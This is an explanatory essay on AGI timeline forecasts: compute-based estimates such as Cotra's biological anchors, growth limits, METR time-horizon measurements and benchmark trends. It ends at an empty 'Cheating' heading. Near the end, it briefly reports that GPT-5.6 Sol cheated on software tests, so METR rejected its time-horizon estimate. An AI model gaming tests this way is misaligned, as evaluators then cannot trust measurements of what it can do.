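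Human behaviour isn't arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, their sentences mostly obey grammar, and the scenes they react to have edges, surfaces and objects. Learning methods succeed because their built-in leanings, called inductive biases, suit the structure of the data. The network that made the breakthrough on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. Children presumably start with strong biases too, since they pick up human behaviour in a couple of decades from far fewer examples than a language model gets. It's still an open question whether engineers will find the right biases for general intelligence, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't shown that they will.

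Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution D in the proof isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes very little. Many easily sampled distributions consist of gibberish that no human would produce.

A better repair of the theorem might start from the fact that people can carry out almost any algorithm with a pencil and enough paper. Some algorithms, such as those that encrypt messages, produce outputs that nobody can learn to predict from examples. If human behaviour includes running these algorithms, then part of it is unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers this argument and isn't persuaded. The task becomes easier if the data include the person's working on paper. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner can predict the coded message, but neither could another person, and no one would call that a failure of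 intelligence. An AI can also run the encryption program itself, as a person would. To save the theorem, someone would have to find human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process can produce such creatures tractably, then either P equals NP or humanity is the result of an exponentially unlikely accident, which people can observe only because it produced them. Shulman and Bostrom worried about this selection effect, and here a sceptic who thinks P and NP differ has to accept it. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than believe in the accident. It seems simpler to accept that a physical process can produce such creatures tractably. Evolution never had to match a given set of examples, and producing some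 intelligent creature may be much easier than the task in the theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues did expose a real gap in the popular argument. Sutskever goes from "the brain is a computer" to "a digital computer can do the same" without giving any reason to think that anyone can find the right program, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But they go too far when they rule it out for "the next few decades or so". None of the variables in their theorem (n, K and k) is a number of years, and tractability doesn't determine what is practical. A tractable method that needed n²⁰ steps would be useless for n = 1,000 on any computer ever built, while delivery companies plan good routes every day although finding the best one is NP-hard. Even a proof that machines can match human work wouldn't show whether they will do so in 2028 or 2300. To choose between those years,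 a forecaster has to estimate how much computation the work takes and how quickly people are acquiring it.

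## Estimates of the computing power that human-level AI needs

The oldest way to forecast when AGI will arrive is based on the human brain. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to do what a brain does, then uses the rate at which computers are improving to predict the year when somebody could afford that much.

The usual unit of computing power is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Running a program fast enough takes a certain number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model. Early forecasters considered only the speed required, in FLOP/s.

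### How fast is a brain?

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with about 10⁹ calculations a second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled this up to 10¹³ for the whole brain and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at up to 10¹⁶ and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s and Kurzweil's in 2011, but nobody had the software to run human-level AI on them. Both men knew that software was a separate problem, but Moravec thought that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

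The most thorough estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to the grant-maker, suggested some of the report's arguments.

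Carlsmith relied most on counting signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second. A very simple model of one signal's effect on the next neuron takes about one FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning would probably fit within the same range, and that the brain's other forms of signalling wouldn't add much.

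Another method, which Moravec used, takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up the computation required. The result depends heavily on how accurate the imitation must be. The retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signaling when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave these numbers less weight, partly because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

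Physics also puts an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP of useful work corresponds to at least one erased bit, matching the brain should take no more than about 10²² FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this argument fairly persuasive, though not conclusive.

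Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹, a million times as much. The true requirement could be well below 10¹⁵. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to build another, but a better builder might need far fewer.

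In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $100,000 bought enough chips to reach the speed in Carlsmith's central estimate. A working substitute for the brain would also need enough memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation of the brain, storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He couldn't store that much, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

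### A lifetime of training

Training a system takes far more computation than running it once. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), also written at Open Philanthropy, uses the cost of training to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might be developed. Cotra defines TAI as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then when a project could afford that much.

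The simplest answer treats growing up as a training run. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets through 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers passed that figure years ago. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by published estimates, or 20 human lifetimes' worth of computation. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes' worth. Hardly anyone thinks either model was AGI.

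One explanation is that the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the figure were 10²¹, a lifetime would come to 10³⁰ FLOP, and Grok 4's training would have used only 1/2,000 of that. If 10¹⁵ is roughly right, today's methods get less out of each FLOP than the brain does. The brain may learn more efficiently, or much of its ability may come from the early structure that evolution gave it.

Comparing computers with the brain can show whether computing power is a barrier to AGI, but not that it is enough. The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time without the software for human-level AI. Someone who expects AGI to need a new kind of algorithm, as Byrnes does, may still find the comparison alarming, because the hardware would already exist when somebody found the algorithm.

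Cotra adjusted the product of 10²⁴ upward because engineers' devices are usually less efficient than nature's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarizes her estimate as about 10²⁷ before her last adjustments and 10²⁸ after them. Grok 4 used a twentieth of the higher figure.

A human lifetime may also be the wrong comparison, because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain. To include evolution, Cotra estimated the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm, which gave a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Over roughly 600 million years, this works out at about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. A training run of that size would use 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4's. Even if training runs grew fivefold every year, they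 would take twenty years to reach that size, and they would cost more than the world's entire income long before then.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A lifetime and the whole of evolution are 17 orders of magnitude apart (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between them, which start from the size of the model and ask how much practice it would need:

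Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person processes in a second. Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain.
- H is the effective horizon: how many subjective seconds the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.
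- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Her central figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
- K·P^α is the number of horizons' worth of data that a model of that size needs. Cotra took K and α from theory and from experiments on how data needs grow with size.

The estimate depends heavily on H. A model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, so H is about a second. A model learning to manage a research project might act for months before anyone can judge the result. Suppose training takes one horizon of data per parameter. If H is 30 seconds, training needs 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. If H is a year, it needs about a million times more. Cotra thought anything from a second to several years was plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

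She ended up with six anchors, which Epoch AI sets out with their weights:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain does by the age of 32, plus a penalty for worse engineering | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is between a second and 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and H is long | 10³³ | 10% |
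| Medium horizon | H is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H is between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is much too low | | 10% |

Cotra gave each anchor a probability distribution around its median and averaged the distributions using the anchors' weights. A plain average of the FLOP figures would have been useless, because even with a weight of one tenth, the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ would have contributed 10⁴⁰, far more than all the other anchors combined.

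She then estimated when someone could afford each amount. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these estimates implied about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

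When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux", but the report became the standard forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he found it the most informative forecast.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses can't help predict when AGI will arrive. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with that much power.

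Yudkowsky also thought that forecasters always assume that the methods of their own day are the ones that will work. Moravec had left out training altogether, but by 2020 long training runs on huge networks seemed so obviously central that forecasters built their models around them. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make those forecasts wrong too, probably by reducing the computing power that AGI needs. He thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers would probably find better ones first.

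One reply is that Cotra never claimed AGI would come from scaling up the methods of 2020. Her approach estimates when brute force would become affordable if nobody found a better method, and Epoch AI describes it as a "soft upper bound" on the date. She said the model gave too little probability to AGI by the later dates, since researchers would have found other routes by then. This is a fair defence of a forecast for 2050, but it makes the method less useful to someone who expects AGI within a few years, because a rough latest date of 2050 is compatible with AGI in either 2027 or 2049.

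Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that a new method usually does something already possible with less computing power. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every line of play, but this would take far more computing power than all the world's computers have. A cleverer Go program finds good moves with much less. Cotra's model already includes improvements of this kind as algorithmic progress. But the reply works only if future discoveries reduce the computing power needed at about the same rate as past ones, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody can know this in advance.

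Yudkowsky offered a biological comparison of his own, with some embarrassment. He thought the right anchor for training lay somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent brain learns as much as it can from experience. He expected new methods to bring training closer to childhood.

### The parameter that was wrong

Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then, its median in the 2050s looked about twenty years too late. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's and Tom Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Davidson had later added AI's contribution to AI research to Cotra's model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

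Cotra and Davidson had been close to right about spending and the price of chips. Their big mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make each FLOP 1.3 times as effective every year, when the data showed a factor of 3. The growth in "effective compute" is the growth in compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Crox found that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6.

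Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. By a rough calculation, effective compute would rise from GPT-3's level to the anchor by 2041 if it grew 3.6 times a year, and by 2031 if it grew 10.7 times a year. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that in 2019 a network could match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower gains on transformative AI, because nobody can train such a system and directly measure what reduces the compute it needs. But later research showed that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty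 of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and Alexander thinks researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute.

The strange anchors turned out to matter much less. With growth of 10.7 times a year, a thousandfold error in an anchor moves the date by only three years. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck.

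Other readers had noticed this weakness before he did. The blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought the model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, noted in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra forecast, and complained that she had used single values where she should have used ranges. Ranges would have given early dates a higher probability. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the typical one in 2026.

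David Schneider-Joseph found a different fault, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Few of these comparisons had anything to do with AI in 2020, and someone who made them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached almost the same estimate.

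In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast. If she had started with faster algorithmic progress, the reader thought, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable. Alexander had looked into this and come to believe it less, because Hernandez and Brown's study was essentially the only one Cotra had to work from, and rounding its figure up would still have given a date that was far too late. The reader answered that in 2022 Cotra had found about five other reasons to shorten her timeline, so she'd had some freedom to choose. Outsiders can't really settle this, and the same suspicion could apply to a forecaster who predicts 2027 and whose friends expect the same date.

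Alexander thinks that no discovery has yet been big enough to invalidate the model, and that progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come before the 2050s. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would pay off quickly or something else would replace it.

The central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. They also warn that the influential models lack independent testing. Some of the newer models no longer rely on comparisons with biology. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates the effective compute that a fully automated coder needs by extrapolating from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

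### How fast is effective compute growing?

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 because of bigger budgets, cheaper computation and longer training runs. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 25 times as much compute, which roughly fits this trend at about fourfold a year. Crox's figure was lower, at 3.6 times a year, because it also reflected companies' plans for the next few years.

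Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Epoch AI's figure of about 3 times a year is the most common, but some analysts get 6 and a few get far more. Because effective compute is a product, the choice matters a great deal. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the results are:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
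| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 6.5 times | 7.4 years |
| 3 times | 15 times | 5.1 years |
| 6 times | 30 times | 4.1 years |
| 20 times (illustrative) | 100 times | 3 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some analysts measure how much less compute it takes to match the previous year's best model. This tends to give a high figure, because developers who are catching up can train on the better model's answers, while reaching a new level first is harder. Analysts also differ on whether they count better training data, or methods that let a model do more computation before it answers. Some discoveries help large models much more than small ones, so an experiment on small models can miss most of the gain.

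Multiplying the two rates also treats them as independent, which they probably aren't. Researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If the supply stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, unless AI systems made up for it by doing the research well.

### AGI by 2030 or slower progress

The people who call the years to about 2030 decisive start from the fact that this growth is unsustainable. A dollar buys roughly 1.35 times as much computation each year, so for training compute to grow fivefold a year, spending on the largest run has to grow nearly fourfold a year unless the run gets longer. A run that lasts much more than a few months risks being out of date when it ends. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would need to spend about $190 billion on one in 2030 and $2.6 trillion on one in 2032.

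Total spending is growing much more slowly than that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies' planned capital spending is up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. With chips providing 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar, that buys about 2.4 times as much new computing power as the year before. The largest training runs can grow faster than the total supply of computing power by using a larger share of it, but only until they use most of it. Even 77% annual growth in spending can't last long, because by 2030 the four companies would be spending about $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of current US GDP.

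Electricity is another limit. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres, the largest in operation is Musk's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site had to triple its power every year, it would need 77 gigawatts by 2030, about twice the average electricity use of the United Kingdom. Developers can spread one training run across several sites, which makes it easier to find grid connections but doesn't reduce the total power needed. Chip production can't rise suddenly either, because the most advanced factories take years to build.

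Developers may also run out of text to train on. They have tended to increase training data roughly with the square root of compute, so they need about ten times more text to use a hundred times more compute. In *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have publicly written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. This is probably the easiest of the limits to overcome, because developers increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers, where the model generates its own practice material.

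Together, these limits suggest that AGI will either arrive while growth is fast or take much longer. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the probable start of the slowdown about four years after GPT-5, or around 2029. Alexander worries about a bottleneck from 2028.

If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year from GPT-3 until 2030, it would reach about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. That is above the medians for Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors, but below the median for her medium-horizon anchor. The long-horizon median would still be 5,000 times higher. Reaching it would take just under four more years at that rate, or nearly seven if growth fell to 3.6 times a year.

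A forecaster who accepts this argument therefore has reason to put more probability on each year before the slowdown than on each year after it. That is why the hypothetical forecast in the first section has an early peak and a long tail. The argument doesn't make AGI by 2030 likely on its own. Someone who thought AGI would need 10³⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods could accept every limit described here and still expect AGI in the late 2030s.

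A fall in investment could end the fast growth sooner. In the same comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that a crash would delay progress by only a year or two. He thought Google would survive, hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply, while Nvidia could cut its very large profit on each chip and keep selling. A reader replied that nobody would then build the next chip factories, so the computing power added each year would stop rising. The reader's point seems stronger than Alexander's if AGI still needs a thousand times more compute, but weak if it needs only ten times more.

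Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, said in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument is mostly about how much extra compute improves models. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them to predict text, which gives a model feedback on every word. They have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model may write thousands of words of reasoning and find out only whether its final answer was right, so it learns much less from each FLOP.

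Reinforcement learning also began as a tiny share of training compute, which made it easy to expand. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training compute, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total, but the next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Much of the other recent improvement has come from letting models think for longer, which takes extra computing power for every question. If Ord is right, models' abilities will grow more slowly even if data centres keep growing as planned. Spending and power figures can't show whether he is right, because they measure only what goes into the models.

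## Extrapolations from tests of what AI systems can do

Forecasters track how AI systems score on tests and estimate when the scores will reach human level. Most tests are hard to extrapolate from because scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models often get close to that within a year or two. METR, the nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, instead rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale with no upper limit.

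### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how the team finds it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks whose results a program can mark. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
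2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it estimates the length.
3. It runs each AI model six times on each task, with tools for writing and running code, and records how often the model succeeds.
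4. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2.

A model's chance of success usually falls gradually as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's success rate at 50% on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% on tasks that take 27 minutes, which makes β about 0.58. On the same curve, the model has a 96% chance of completing a one-minute task and still has a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

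A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI spends working on it. When an AI succeeds, it usually takes several times less time than a human would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its time horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

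### From minutes to a working day

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some faulty tasks, added longer ones and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision. Two months later, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so those values are no longer exact.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
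| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, three years after GPT-4 came out. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in that time is a 270-fold rise, or one doubling every four and a half months.

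People quote several other doubling times, mostly because they start the series at different dates:

| Doubling time | Period | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, or about 7 months | Since 2019 | New measurements joined to old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| 131 days, or just over 4 months | Since 2023 | New tasks; the old tasks gave 165 days |
| 89 days, or about 3 months | Since 2024 | New tasks; the old tasks gave 109 days |

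METR had suspected since 2025 that progress had sped up to a doubling about every four months. The January revision made this look more likely, but it also showed how much the rate depends on the choice of tasks. The revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising those for later ones makes the trend steeper. The new fit rests on only 11 models that set a record when they came out, and the 89-day figure uses only the more recent of those.

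There is no reliable measurement for any later model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the result depended so much on how METR treated cheating that it rejected every version of the estimate. In early September, Mythos Preview was still the newest model on METR's chart. Some forecasters now infer horizons from other tests. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best models of late 2026 can do tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Nobody has checked this estimate by timing tasks.

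### The date of a year-long task

Suppose a forecaster starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and wants to know when an AI will be able to do a month's work, which is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is log₂(167/16), or 3.4. A work-year of 2,000 hours is log₂(2000/16), or 7 doublings away. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the dates:

| Doubling time | A work-month | A work-year |
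|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

All six dates fall within about four years of the starting point. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, each date is one doubling time earlier.

This table covers tasks like METR's. To forecast AGI from it, one has to assume that long tasks in general resemble the ones METR tested. A system that can do a year of programming with a clear specification and automatic marking might not be able to run a school for a year, or choose a research problem worth a year's work. The forecaster also has to decide which task length counts as AGI. Choosing a work-month instead of a work-year makes the forecast date 14 months earlier at the four-month pace, and METR's data provide no basis for choosing between them.

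Todd wrote in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that if current trends simply continued, they would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years. He reports a common argument that progress should speed up, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks may need little more to manage one of several months. A reader objected that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a big feature in a few weeks is nowhere near ready to direct a large project for years. The reader had become more doubtful of the argument over the previous six months.

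*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that with horizons doubling about every three and a half months, at least one of three things must be true: models can max out these tests without being close to AGI, the pace is temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. The essay guesses, as Ord does, that the pace will drop once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Even then, two years at the faster pace would make models' horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

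### The Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath

METR's series could reflect peculiarities of one set of tasks, so it helps to compare it with a broader measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from all the results together, and it can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. It estimates scores of about 126 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

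Epoch AI estimates that the index has recently risen 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), though OpenAI's models score higher on that version than on the original. In a study inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

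The ECI score has no unit, and no one knows which value would be AGI, but forecasters can translate it into time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months if scores rise 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if they rise 16.4. These rates agree with METR's recent ones, but the rule comes from models METR had already measured, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent match would be.

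The rule has had one rough test. Todd used a similar link with Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, but Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours.

Scores have risen more sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard, research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found many errors in its problems and issued a corrected set of 43 in June 2026.

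AI went from solving 5% of the problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has stalled. But that rise is nearly useless for extrapolation. A percentage climbs fastest in the middle of its range and can't go past 100%, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on how difficult Epoch AI made the problems. Astra's score sets a lower limit on what AI can do in mathematics, and Epoch AI needs harder problems to learn more.

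### A shortage of long tasks

METR is running out of hard tasks in the same way. To measure a model's horizon, it needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than*. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months in a forecast that assumes the horizon doubles every four months. Lee reports that David Rein of METR told readers the measurement was "extremely noisy".

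The problem predates Opus 4.6. *How to game the METR plot* criticized METR for basing important readings on just 14 of its original tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR's curve gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours long, and those few failures pulled the whole curve down.

METR responded in January 2026 by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated".

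Noise in the latest measurements matters less to the long trend. Even without Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the measurements rise from 3.5 minutes to over five hours in less than three years. The noise matters most to the claim that progress sped up in 2026, because that claim depends on the least reliable points.

### Half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. A firm wouldn't keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. He thinks reliability is the main problem with these systems, and a graph of what they can do half the time doesn't address it.

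The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Opus 4.5's horizon is nearly five hours at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If its curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, its horizon at 99% would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success levels. In that case, a stricter standard delays the dates but doesn't change the growth rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours is two doublings below 16 hours. At four months per doubling, a forecaster who requires 80% success adds eight months, which moves the forecast date for a work-month horizon from May 2027 to January 2028.

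The 50% and 80% horizons may have grown at different rates since then. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon rose quickly up to o3, in spring 2025, and more slowly afterwards, while the 50% horizon kept climbing. One reader suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures, which some METR staff also suspected. If the difference is real, a forecaster can't estimate when AI will do a task reliably just by adding eight months to the date when it can do the task half the time.

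How much reliability matters depends on the job. If a program the AI wrote fails its tests, the user can easily ask it to try again, though GPT-5's results suggest that retrying helps on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. On a task where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a 50% success rate may be useless.

### Cheating

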